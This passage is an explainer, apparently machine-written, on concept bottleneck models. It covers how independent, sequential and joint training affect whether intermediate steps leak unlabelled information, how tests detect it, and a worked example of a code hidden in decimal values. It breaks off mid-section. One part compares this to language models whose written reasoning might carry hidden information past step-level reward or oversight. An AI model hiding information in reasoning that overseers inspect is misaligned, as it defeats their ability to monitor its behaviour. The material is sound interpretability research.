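# How the training schedule determines whether supervised intermediate steps stay honest

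## What are supervised intermediate steps, and in what order can they be trained?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of named properties of its input, then computes its answer from those properties alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade knee osteoarthritis. Their network predicts ten features that radiologists look for in an x-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then predicts the severity of the disease from those ten values. A radiologist who notices that the network has mistaken an artifact on the film for a bone spur can correct that one value and get a new grade. An ordinary network computes the grade from pixels through layers whose units have no names, so a radiologist can't correct it this way.

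Each of the ten values is a supervised intermediate step, meaning a value inside the system that training pushes toward a human-given label and from which the system then computes its final answer. Such steps are appealing on the assumption that the value labelled "bone spur" gives the rest of the network information about bone spurs and nothing else. A step is honest if it carries its labelled meaning and nothing else that the next stage uses. "Honest" here describes information, not intent. Whether steps stay honest depends a good deal on the order in which engineers train the two stages.

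The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". Koh and colleagues recount that researchers had built two-stage systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy, but interest has since returned. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred papers on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

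### Two stages, three objectives

The input is x, the true labels of the steps are c, and the true answer is y. The first stage, g, maps the input to predicted steps, ĉ = g(x), and the second stage, f, maps those to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The step loss L_C measures the error between ĉ and c, summed over all the steps, and the task loss L_Y measures the error between ŷ and y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising these losses. In each formula, the sum runs over the training examples.

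**Independent training** solves two separate problems:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

The step loss updates only the first stage, and the task loss updates only the second. During training, the second stage receives the true labels. At test time there are no labels, so it receives the first stage's predictions instead. These are unlike the inputs it was trained on, such as a 0.7 where it had seen only 0 or 1, or a combination of features that no real knee shows.

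**Sequential training** fits the first stage in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the second stage to its predictions:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g held fixed

The task loss still cannot change the first stage. But the second stage now receives predictions in training as well as at test time, so it can adapt to them, for instance by giving little weight to a feature that the first stage predicts badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends this schedule as a compromise that has no mismatch between training and testing. A smaller mismatch can remain, however, because the first stage makes its training predictions on the same images it learned from, and networks usually do better on those than on new ones.

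**Joint training** fits both stages at once, on a weighted sum:

f and g together minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

The second stage again receives predictions in training and at test time, but the task loss now updates both stages. Training can therefore shift the ten values in whatever direction improves the severity grade, as long as the improvement outweighs any increase in the step loss.

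The concept weight λ sets how strongly the step loss counts relative to the task loss. The first stage is trained on the gradient of the task loss plus λ times the gradient of the step loss. As λ approaches zero, the second term vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end model. Its middle layer still has ten units, but nothing ties any of them to bone spurs. Dividing the whole objective by λ gives L_C + L_Y/λ, which has its minimum in the same place, so for very large λ the step loss alone determines the first stage. The second stage doesn't affect the step loss, so it continues to fit the task loss using the predictions the first stage has settled on, which is sequential training.

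No value of λ, however large, makes the training independent, because the second stage always learns from predictions instead of true labels.

### Leakage

The form in which a step passes between the stages also matters. A soft step is a real number, usually a probability such as 0.93 or the raw score behind it. A hard step is a yes or no, which the system gets by rounding the probability. Sequential and joint models normally pass soft steps. An independently trained second stage can take either kind at test time.

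*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example of how a soft step can carry information that its labels don't. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using only two labelled concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the labels can't distinguish them. But the first stage might give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and dogs 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. Every prediction is correct about whether the animal has fur or a tail, yet the second stage can separate cats from dogs perfectly by checking which number is larger. If all four numbers were rounded to 1, it could no longer do so.

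Leakage is the name for this surplus. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a conditional mutual information:

I(Y; ĉ | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given the true labels, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true labels and the predicted steps. Leakage is the difference between them, which measures how much the predictions reveal about the answer beyond what the true labels reveal. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the labels leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft predictions remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

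Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the same formula. In a preliminary run with joint models on synthetic data, their estimate of leakage fell as λ rose, as expected if the step loss limits the effect of the task loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage through soft steps in sequentially trained models too.

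The model computes the predicted steps from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does. The leakage that the formula measures is therefore at most I(Y; X | c), the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the labels. If this quantity is above zero, the concept set is incomplete. Otherwise, the formula gives zero for every model, regardless of how it was trained.

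A single step can still carry more information than its own label in that case. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore defines leakage for one step at a time. Task leakage occurs when a predicted step contains more information about the answer than its true label does, I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when it contains more information about another concept than its true label does, I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). A "red wing" value that also encodes the shape of the beak would be inter-concept leakage even if the full set of labels determined the species.

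### Two kinds of side channel

Unlabelled information can reach the second stage by two routes, which researchers describe with overlapping terms. In the cat and dog example, it travels inside a labelled value, using the spare capacity of a number that only needed to encode yes or no. The other route is a separate path that designers add on purpose, usually because their concept set is incomplete. The second stage then computes f(ĉ, z), where z is an additional, unlabelled output of the network. Debot and Marra (2025) call such designs concept sidechannel models in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*.

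Information can flow through an added path even when no labels are missing. Debot and Marra point out that a second stage too simple to combine the concepts properly will also rely on z. For example, a linear layer cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present" from the two concepts, although they determine the answer completely.

Correcting a step affects the two routes differently. Overwriting a soft value with its true label erases any other information the value carried. The correction leaves an added path unchanged, and Koh and colleagues object to such a path because the direct connection from input to answer may contain its own version of the concept the user has just corrected. But an added path is easy to see, and an engineer can test it by feeding z a value that does not depend on the input and counting how many answers change. Spare capacity can't be tested this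 way because the extra information is in the same number as the concept.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted step with its true value to see how the answer changes. It changes a number inside the model and does not test what causes what in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it, yet correcting a "swelling" value can improve the predicted arthritis grade.

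Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, put the idea in a form that allows for bad results. Choose a set S of steps to correct, leave the others as predicted, and hold any added path fixed. Let R(S) be the average task loss afterwards and R(∅) the average task loss with no corrections. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

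and the intervention is harmful if this number is positive. When S holds every step the harm is full, and when S leaves some out it is partial. Partial correction is the likelier case in practice, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and few users will check them all.

Interventions give a rough test of honesty. If the second stage uses the "bone spur" value only as information about bone spurs, then replacing the predicted value with the true one should help, or at least do no harm on average. The test is rough because factors other than leakage also affect how a model responds, as the results below show.

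### The two datasets

Much of the evidence on training schedules comes from two collections of images. One is the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which gathered knee x-rays from people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The answer is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard severity score. They merged its two lowest levels, so it runs from 0 to 3. They started with 18 candidate features, dropped the 8 that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, and used the other 10 as concepts. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts are close to the reasoning behind the answer. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

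The "true" labels are not fully reliable. The Initiative assessed most of the features only in participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the dataset's users fill in zeros for everyone else. For most concepts, the label also comes from only one radiologist, whereas two radiologists graded each x-ray.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the answer to predict is the species. Non-expert crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their marks were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

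This vote makes CUB an unusual test because the concept labels then depend only on the species, so an independently trained second stage learns from at most 200 different inputs. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that a network can then recognise the species first and fill in the attributes from it, so the post's experiments use the unvoted labels. The vote can also make the leakage formula uninformative, because if no two species share the same 112 voted attributes, the labels determine the answer, H(Y | c) is zero, and the formula returns zero whatever the model does. Definitions that apply to one step at a time are more useful for these labels.

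### The first comparison

Koh and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on both datasets, along with a standard end-to-end model that had the same architecture but no step loss. The OAI figures are root mean squared errors, and the CUB figures are the share of wrong predictions.

| Training | Task error, OAI | Task error, CUB | Step error, OAI | Step error, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
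| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 | – | – |

The schedule made little difference on the x-rays. Independent training looks slightly worse, but the gap is smaller than the variation in its results between random seeds (±0.024). Letting the task loss reshape the steps did not improve on sequential training, and all three models did at least as well as the end-to-end model. The concepts are close to how radiologists grade, so there may have been little room for improvement.

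On the CUB bird dataset, joint training was about four percentage points more accurate than independent or sequential training, closing roughly two thirds of the gap to the end-to-end model. Independent and sequential training were about equally accurate. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports similar CUB accuracies for the two, 70.38% for independent and 69.87% for sequential. Joint training lost its advantage on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that changes the backgrounds between training and testing.

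The joint model's four-point advantage on CUB could have come from leakage, since training could shift its concepts toward the answer, or from more accurate concepts. The joint model predicted the concepts slightly better than the others did (3.1% wrong against 3.4%), so the table does not establish leakage. It does show that step error is a poor way to detect leakage. A first stage can match its labels as well as the other models do, or better, and still pass on extra information, as happened with the cats and dogs.

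The schedules differed more when concepts were corrected to their true values. On OAI, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the task error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly the worst before any correction but the best once all ten concepts were corrected. Corrections also worked best on the independent model for CUB.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to the inputs each second stage was trained on. A fully corrected set of steps resembles the independent model's training inputs but not those of the sequential and joint models. The weaker response of those two models therefore has at least two possible causes, and the size of the shortfall isn't enough to tell them apart. The correction may have removed leaked information that the second stage relied on, or it may only have produced values unlike any it was trained on.

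As a control, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on OAI with λ = 0.01 instead of the λ = 1 used for their main joint model. Its concepts matched the labels less well, and replacing them all with the true values made the answers slightly worse. In the notation of Verghese and colleagues, η was positive for the full set. Koh and colleagues also chose λ = 0.01 for their main joint model on CUB, but there only 3.1% of the concepts were wrong. A given λ means little by itself because it weighs one loss against another, and the two datasets use different kinds of loss over different numbers of concepts. Yet corrections also failed to improve the CUB joint model's answers, so a close match to the labels does not guarantee that corrections will help.

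Two further findings are reasons not to treat interventions as a pure measure of honesty. The joint model for CUB passed on raw scores, which have no natural "true" value, so the experimenters had to correct a concept by setting its score to an extreme of the range seen in training. When they passed probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224. On OAI, they replaced the second stage with a single linear layer and found that corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. This happened even with the independent model, whose second stage had learned from true labels and so had no leaked information to lose.

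Later work reports that corrections can reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that joint models with soft steps lose accuracy partway through a series of corrections to CUB concepts, and attributes the dips to leakage. Unfamiliar inputs could again be part of the cause, since a half-corrected set of steps mixes true and predicted values. Verghese and colleagues find that corrections more often do harm when the concept set is incomplete, and that training a model to do well with every concept corrected does not reliably protect it when a user corrects only some.

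### Counterparts in pipelines and language models

The same three ingredients also appear in systems other than concept bottleneck models. A modular pipeline is a chain of separately defined components, such as a detector that finds the cars in a camera image and a planner that steers around them. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its developers can reward individual lines of that reasoning (a process reward) as well as the final result (an outcome reward).

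| | Concept bottleneck model | Modular pipeline | Language model with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A predicted concept, such as "bone spur" | One module's output, such as a list of detected cars | A written line of reasoning |
| Step loss | Error against the concept label | Error against that module's own labels | Process reward |
| Task loss | Error in the grade or species | Error in the final output | Outcome reward |

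The pipeline column is a fairly literal translation. If a module's output has labels, engineers can train the next module on those labels, on the first module's frozen predictions, or jointly with the first module. The definition of leakage is unchanged.

The last column is only an analogy. A process reward scores a line of text as good or bad, and many different lines can earn the same score, so it does not push the step toward one labelled value the way a step loss does. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so there is no separate first stage to freeze. The question normally stays in the model's input while it writes the answer, so the answer need not pass through the reasoning, as in a concept model whose added path from input to answer is always open. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* suggests that its findings on birds may bear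 on information hidden in written reasoning, but this is a conjecture from a single kind of image model.

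## How can one tell whether an intermediate step carries hidden information?

Intermediate steps can match their labels perfectly and still carry hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two joint models trained with concept weights of λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with exactly known attributes such as colour and shape. Both models reached 1.000 on concept accuracy and task accuracy. When given the true concept values in place of all their predicted ones, the λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 0.674 short of the reference accuracy and so got most of its answers wrong.

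Measuring accuracy involves rounding the predictions, which hides the difference between these models, just as it hid the code in the cat and dog example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that a unit able to predict a concept may also encode other things. Low accuracy doesn't show that a step carries hidden information either. If a first stage misjudges wing colour in blurred photographs, its errors may reveal nothing about the species.

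Better tests look either for extra information in the predicted values or for signs that the second stage relies on it. The two kinds of test can give different results because a value may contain information that the second stage ignores. Under the definition used here, such a step is still honest.

### Correcting every concept

The comparison on 3dshapes is an intervention on the full set of concepts. Parisini and colleagues hold that a poor result on this test proves leakage, but a good result does not rule it out.

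The first half follows from the idea that correcting honest steps should not make a model perform worse. If a model given the true concepts performs much worse than those concepts allow, it must have relied on something that the correction erased.

This proof needs two conditions. One is that the second stage can handle true labels as inputs. If the first stage always outputs 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, its outputs contain the same information as 1 and 0, but a second stage trained only on 0.8 and 0.2 might still respond badly to 1 and 0. Koh and colleagues raised this problem of unfamiliar inputs. An experimenter can reduce it by correcting a concept to a value that the first stage typically gives when the concept is present, instead of to exactly 1.

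The other condition is that the labels are correct. *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* uses the CUB bird photographs with each image's own noisy annotations instead of the cleaned-up species-level ones. Correcting all the concepts lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 15% in joint models, and from about 40% to about 30% in sequential models, whose concepts were trained without the task loss. Bad labels or unfamiliar inputs may therefore explain some of the joint models' drop, but it is hard to attribute all 55 points to them when the sequential models lost only 10.

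A good result is weaker evidence because true concepts can be enough for the answer even if the model normally uses more. Take the cats and dogs from the previous section, whose "fur" and "tail" values differed by 0.02 in a direction that gave away the species. Add a third concept, "retractable claws", which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Let the second stage compute

score = (claws − 0.5) + 50 × (fur − tail)

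and answer "cat" when the score is positive. A typical cat scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and a typical dog −1.5. After a full correction, fur and tail are both 1, the second term vanishes, and the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Every answer is still right, so the model passes. Yet if the first stage misses a cat's claws and outputs 0, the score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model answers "cat" anyway. The hidden signal has overruled the named concept. Someone reading the concepts would see an animal without retractable claws and have no way to explain the answer.

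Such passes are likely on CUB because the labels usually supplied with it almost determine the species. Given the true labels, a second stage can get nearly everything right even if it has also learned to use other information. A separate dispute is whether leakage that does show up under correction makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the evidence for this claim often inconclusive.

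### Comparing the model with an oracle

Another test leaves the model's inputs unchanged and compares its accuracy with that of an oracle, a classifier that receives only the true concepts. If the model beats the best possible oracle, its predicted concepts must contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't.

In the Alignment Forum experiments on unvoted CUB labels, an independently trained second stage, which is an oracle of this kind when given true labels, reached 40 to 50% accuracy. The joint models reached about 70% from their own predicted concepts. Part of this gap could arise without hidden information, since a network's prediction of a wing's colour from the image may be more accurate than a careless annotator's label. But sequential models also predict concepts from the image, and they reached only about 40%.

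Comparing a model with its oracle can't detect leakage when the concept set is complete, because the oracle then scores close to 100% and no model can beat it. A leaking model can also score below its oracle if it predicts many concepts wrongly and these errors lower its accuracy more than the leaked information raises it.

Makonnen and colleagues avoid that second difficulty by giving the true concept labels to both of the classifiers they compare. One predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their average log losses estimates I(Y; ĉ | c), the conditional measure of leakage from the previous section. To check the estimate, they built artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. The true concepts depended on the first b features of the input. The remaining features went into a leakage term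 that affected both the "predicted" concepts and the answer, so a larger b left less information to leak.

The estimates fell as b rose in nearly all configurations, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. Some estimates in the smallest setting were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Each estimate is the difference between the results of two imperfect classifiers, so a small positive value on a small dataset is weak evidence of hidden information.

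*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* offers a version that also works when the full concept set determines the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) first ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then compares predictions made from learned concepts with predictions made from true ones, while limiting both to the weakest concept, then the weakest two, and so on up to all k:

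LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Here gap_ℓ is how much better the learned concepts predict the answer than the true ones do when only the ℓ weakest concepts are available, and Z scales the result so that values near 1 indicate heavy leakage. A few nearly irrelevant labels should predict the answer poorly, so if their learned versions predict it well, they contain other information. In one illustration, a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

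### Predicting one concept from another

To test for inter-concept leakage, such as a wing value that also encodes beak shape, a researcher can train one small classifier to predict the beak label from the predicted wing value and another to predict it from the true wing label. The second classifier provides a baseline because some concepts are correlated. If red wings usually come with short beaks, even a wing value with no leakage helps predict the beak label.

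The oracle impurity score compares these two levels of success over all pairs of concepts. The niche impurity score detects information spread over several values. For each concept, it excludes the values most closely associated with that concept and measures how well the remaining values together still predict it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses both scores to compare training methods, including on concept sets with some concepts deliberately removed.

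Both scores require another labelled concept to predict. In the original cats and dogs example, neither label varies, so no classifier can learn to predict one from the other, and the impurity scores do not detect the leak.

### The concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues propose a pair of scores that replace the trained classifiers with mutual information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has since adopted them and writes them in this form. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

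CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

and the interconcept leakage of a pair is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

CTL expresses a single step's task leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer. ICL measures how much more two predicted concepts have in common than their true labels do.

For the cats and dogs, the fur label gives none of the one bit needed to identify the species and the fur prediction gives all of it, so CTL for fur is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. ICL for the pair is also 1, because one can infer from a fur prediction of 0.95 that the tail prediction is 0.93, even though the two labels share no information. ICL detects this shared signal, which the impurity scores would miss, because it compares the predictions with each other.

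The scores complement each other. Suppose the lighting in a photograph moves both values up or down together between 0.80 and 0.98, and the species determines only which is slightly larger. Neither value alone is much help in predicting the species, so CTL is close to zero for both. But a second stage can recover the species exactly by subtracting one value from the other. ICL is high because the values rise and fall together.

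Subtracting two amounts of information can also hide leakage. If a true label provides 0.5 bits about the answer, and a noisy prediction keeps 0.3 of those bits and adds 0.2 from elsewhere, the numerator of CTL is zero because both amounts are 0.5 bits. The conditional measure would count the added 0.2 bits, unless the other labels already provided them. Soft concepts are real numbers, so researchers must group them into bins or use an estimator to compute their entropies, and both scores depend on that choice.

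Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how models behave under interventions, and do so better than earlier measures. This is good evidence that a high score has practical consequences, but weaker evidence that a low score rules out leakage. Interventions miss some leakage, as they did in the model with the claws, so a score could predict their results closely and miss the same cases.

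Neither score detects an added path that bypasses the concepts, because both examine only the labelled values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores near zero for an energy-based concept model, a design it describes as predicting from the image rather than from its concepts. The labelled values in such a model can be free of hidden information because the model relies on them so little for its answer. A simple check is to correct those values and see whether the answer changes.

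Skirzyński and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about any score that uses true labels as its baseline. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models they reviewed, 72 used CUB, a dataset whose annotations are noisy and often missing. Their own benchmarks use generated data, such as pictures of fictional robots in which a known rule links the body parts to the type of robot, so an experimenter can tell a fault in the model from a fault in the labels.

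### Measuring what the second stage relies on

The information scores show that a signal is available, but a separate measurement is needed to show that it affects the answer. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes one called Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which concerns the role of irrelevant concepts in a model's decision. If "has a tail" strongly influences a decision to which tails should be irrelevant, the value labelled "tail" probably carries other information.

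They used the measure to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and found that on the common datasets they tested, image classifiers can match the best published accuracy using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. However, the measure can't detect information hidden in a relevant concept, because that concept is supposed to contribute. For example, a value for "bone spur" should influence an arthritis grade, so its influence doesn't show whether the value also carries other information.

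### Swapping stages between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test the two stages as if they were interchangeable parts. They train several models separately on the same concepts, then connect the first stage of one to the second stage of another. If "red wing" means the same in both models, the new pair should work about as well as the old ones. If each first stage has developed a private code that only its own partner can read, accuracy should fall. The swap drop, for first stage b and second stage a, is

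Δ(b→a) = Acc(a→a) − Acc(b→a)

On CUB, they trained five joint models with λ = 1 and tested all 20 mismatched pairs, each combining one model's first stage with another's second stage. Average accuracy fell by 0.49 points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. Individual drops varied more, mainly because one weak first stage reached only about 67% with every second stage, including its own. A large drop in a single pair can therefore reflect a weak first stage rather than a private code, but averaging over all pairs cancels this effect.

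The results were very different on an artificial task, in which the models sorted pictures of coloured shapes, described by ten yes-or-no concepts, into five classes. The table gives percentages for the ordinary joint models and for models trained with a modified method, "multi-head".

| λ | Training | Own second stage | Swapped second stage | Concepts matching labels | Second stage given true concepts |
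|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 1 | Multi-head | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | Joint | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | Multi-head | 100.0 | 48.6 | 62.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.01 | Joint | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.01 | Multi-head | 100.0 | 27.1 | 52.9 | 29.2 |

At low λ the joint models still solved the task almost perfectly, but a swap reduced their accuracy to nearly 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five classes. Results varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations above 20 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each model had effectively shuffled the meanings of its ten values, so the meanings matched by chance in only a few pairs.

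Checking step accuracy would have revealed this severe failure without any swapping, because the concepts matched their labels little better than a coin toss would. A harder test would use models like the λ = 0.01 model on 3dshapes, whose concepts were perfectly accurate but whose answers still collapsed when the concepts were corrected.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggest multi-head training as a remedy. It trains one first stage with five second stages at once, so that a private code helps only if all five can use it. The second stages are single linear layers and would all converge on the same solution if they received the same inputs, so the method blanks out a different random fifth of the concept values for each. At λ = 0.1 this nearly doubled the accuracy of swapped pairs, from 26.1% to 48.6%, but more than a third of the concept values were still wrong. Simply raising λ to 1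 solved the problem completely on this task. A further version, which also penalises reliance on poorly detected concepts, did slightly better on the artificial data at low λ but lowered the CUB models' accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with ordinary joint training.

The same study also checked for a simpler code, in which the second stage only counts the concepts present. When the CUB second stages received true concept values in scrambled positions, their accuracy fell from at least 98% to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, so they did depend on which concepts were present. Because this check uses true labels, it cannot detect information hidden in the decimals of predicted values.

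A more serious problem with the swap test is that models pass it if they hide information in the same way, because each can use the other's code. *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* found that joint models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network shared a code, so a second stage worked well with concepts from a model it had never been trained with. Networks trained from scratch did not share a code, though they were also far less accurate.

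All five CUB models in the swap study started from the same image classifier, Inception-v3, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their drop of half a point therefore rules out codes peculiar to a single training run, but all five could still have inherited a code from that classifier. Swapping stages between models with different pretrained networks, or with different values of λ, would be a stricter test. A failure in that test would be harder to interpret, because two honest first stages can still differ in confidence, and a second stage trained on values near 0.9 for "yes" may make errors when it receives 0.6.

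## Why does joint training put task information into the intermediate steps?

Joint training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, and extra information in the steps can often reduce that sum. An invented example shows by how much.

Suppose a bird belongs to a certain species if it has at least two of three features: a red wing, a hooked beak and a striped tail. Each feature occurs in half of all birds, independently of the other two, and every photograph clearly shows which of them the bird has. Annotators labelled the wing and the beak but not the tail, so the concept set is incomplete.

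With honest steps, the second stage only has information about the wing and the beak. These agree in half of all birds, which settles the majority. In the other half they disagree and the majority depends on the tail, so the second stage can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. The usual task loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This loss can be zero when the wing and beak agree but is ln 2 when they disagree, so the average is 0.5 ln 2 = 0.347 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

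### A code in the decimals

The first stage can vary its confidence about the wing according to the tail. In this example, it outputs 0.99 for a red wing if the tail is striped and 0.90 if it is plain. For a wing of another colour, it outputs 0.10 if the tail is striped and 0.01 if it is plain. The beak value stays at 0.99 or 0.01. The second stage adds 1.04 times the wing value to the beak value and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 1.02. The table lists the birds that honest steps left undecided.

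| Red wing | Hooked beak | Striped tail | Correct answer | Wing value | Beak value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.040 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.946 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.094 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.000 |

Every answer is now right. Birds with both labelled features total more than 1.9 and birds with neither total less than 0.12, so those answers stay right. The margins in the table are small, but the second stage can magnify them by multiplying the distance from 1.02 before converting it to a probability. A multiplier of 300 brings the task loss below 0.001 nats, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

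The code barely raises the step loss, and the wing value still rounds to the correct answer for every bird. For a red wing, a value of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010 nats and a value of 0.90 gives 0.105, so using each for half of the birds raises the average loss from 0.010 to 0.058. Joint training multiplies this increase of 0.048 by λ, while the code reduces the task loss by 0.347. The code therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 0.347 / 0.048, or about 7.3.

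The gradient of the task loss can push the model toward this code. Suppose the steps start out honest, and higher wing and beak values make the second stage more likely to answer "yes". For a bird with a red wing, a straight beak and a striped tail, the correct answer is "yes", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.5, so the gradient pushes both values up. For the same bird with a plain tail, the correct answer is "no", so the gradient pushes both values down. The first stage has the tail in its input, so over many updates its wing and beak values come to depend on the tail. In sequential training, this gradient updates only the second stage.

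Raising λ above 7.3 stops this particular code from reducing the total loss, but a code with a smaller gap between its two values still can. With values of 0.99 and 0.98, the step loss rises by only 0.005 nats, and the code reduces the total loss for any λ up to about 68. With 0.99 and 0.989, the limit is nearly 700. In general, a gap of δ raises the step loss by about δ/2, so the code reduces the total loss whenever λ is below roughly 0.69/δ. Some gap is small enough to meet this condition for any λ, so a higher concept weight shrinks the signal without removing it.

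When labels are uncertain, the signal adds even less to the step loss. Suppose annotators tick "red wing" for only 90% of the birds that have one, and miss the others at random. The best honest value for a red wing is then 0.90. Moving it to 0.91 or 0.89 according to the tail adds about 0.0006 nats to the step loss, and this lowers the total loss for λ up to about 620. When the labels are certain, the same gap of 0.02, between 0.99 and 0.97, adds 0.010 nats and lowers the total loss only for λ up to about 34. This is because the step loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift in either direction from the best honest value barely raises it. Both the knee and the bird labels are noisy.

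These calculations describe the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. The second stage needs a steeper slope to use a fainter signal. Gradient descent takes a long time to produce steep slopes, and many training recipes penalise the large weights they require. On real photographs, the first stage's errors could also be much larger than a gap of 0.001. A large λ can therefore suppress leakage in practice even where some leakage would lower the loss.

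Networks do learn such codes. In *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, Cunningham trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on random strings of 2N binary digits. It compressed each string into N numbers, and an extra loss pushed each number toward one of the first N digits, leaving no separate numbers for the rest. The trained encoder kept each number close to its assigned digit and stored the other digits in small variations around it, much as the wing value stores the tail. It learned the assigned digits quickly and the hidden ones more slowly, so stopping training early would have kept much of the hidden information out. Cunningham expects this difference in speed to be smaller in more complex settings.

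### Three concepts, two labels

Mahinpei and colleagues tested almost exactly the majority task. Each example begins with three independent random numbers centred on zero. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the answer is whether at least two of them are. The network receives seven features calculated from the numbers. Six are one of the numbers plus its own sine or cosine, and the seventh is the sum of the three squares. They used 2,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

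The experiment used three kinds of joint model. The first had three units in its concept layer, with labels for x, y and z. The second had only two units, with labels for x and y. The third added an unlabelled unit to those two, in the hope that it would represent z and keep information about z out of the labelled units.

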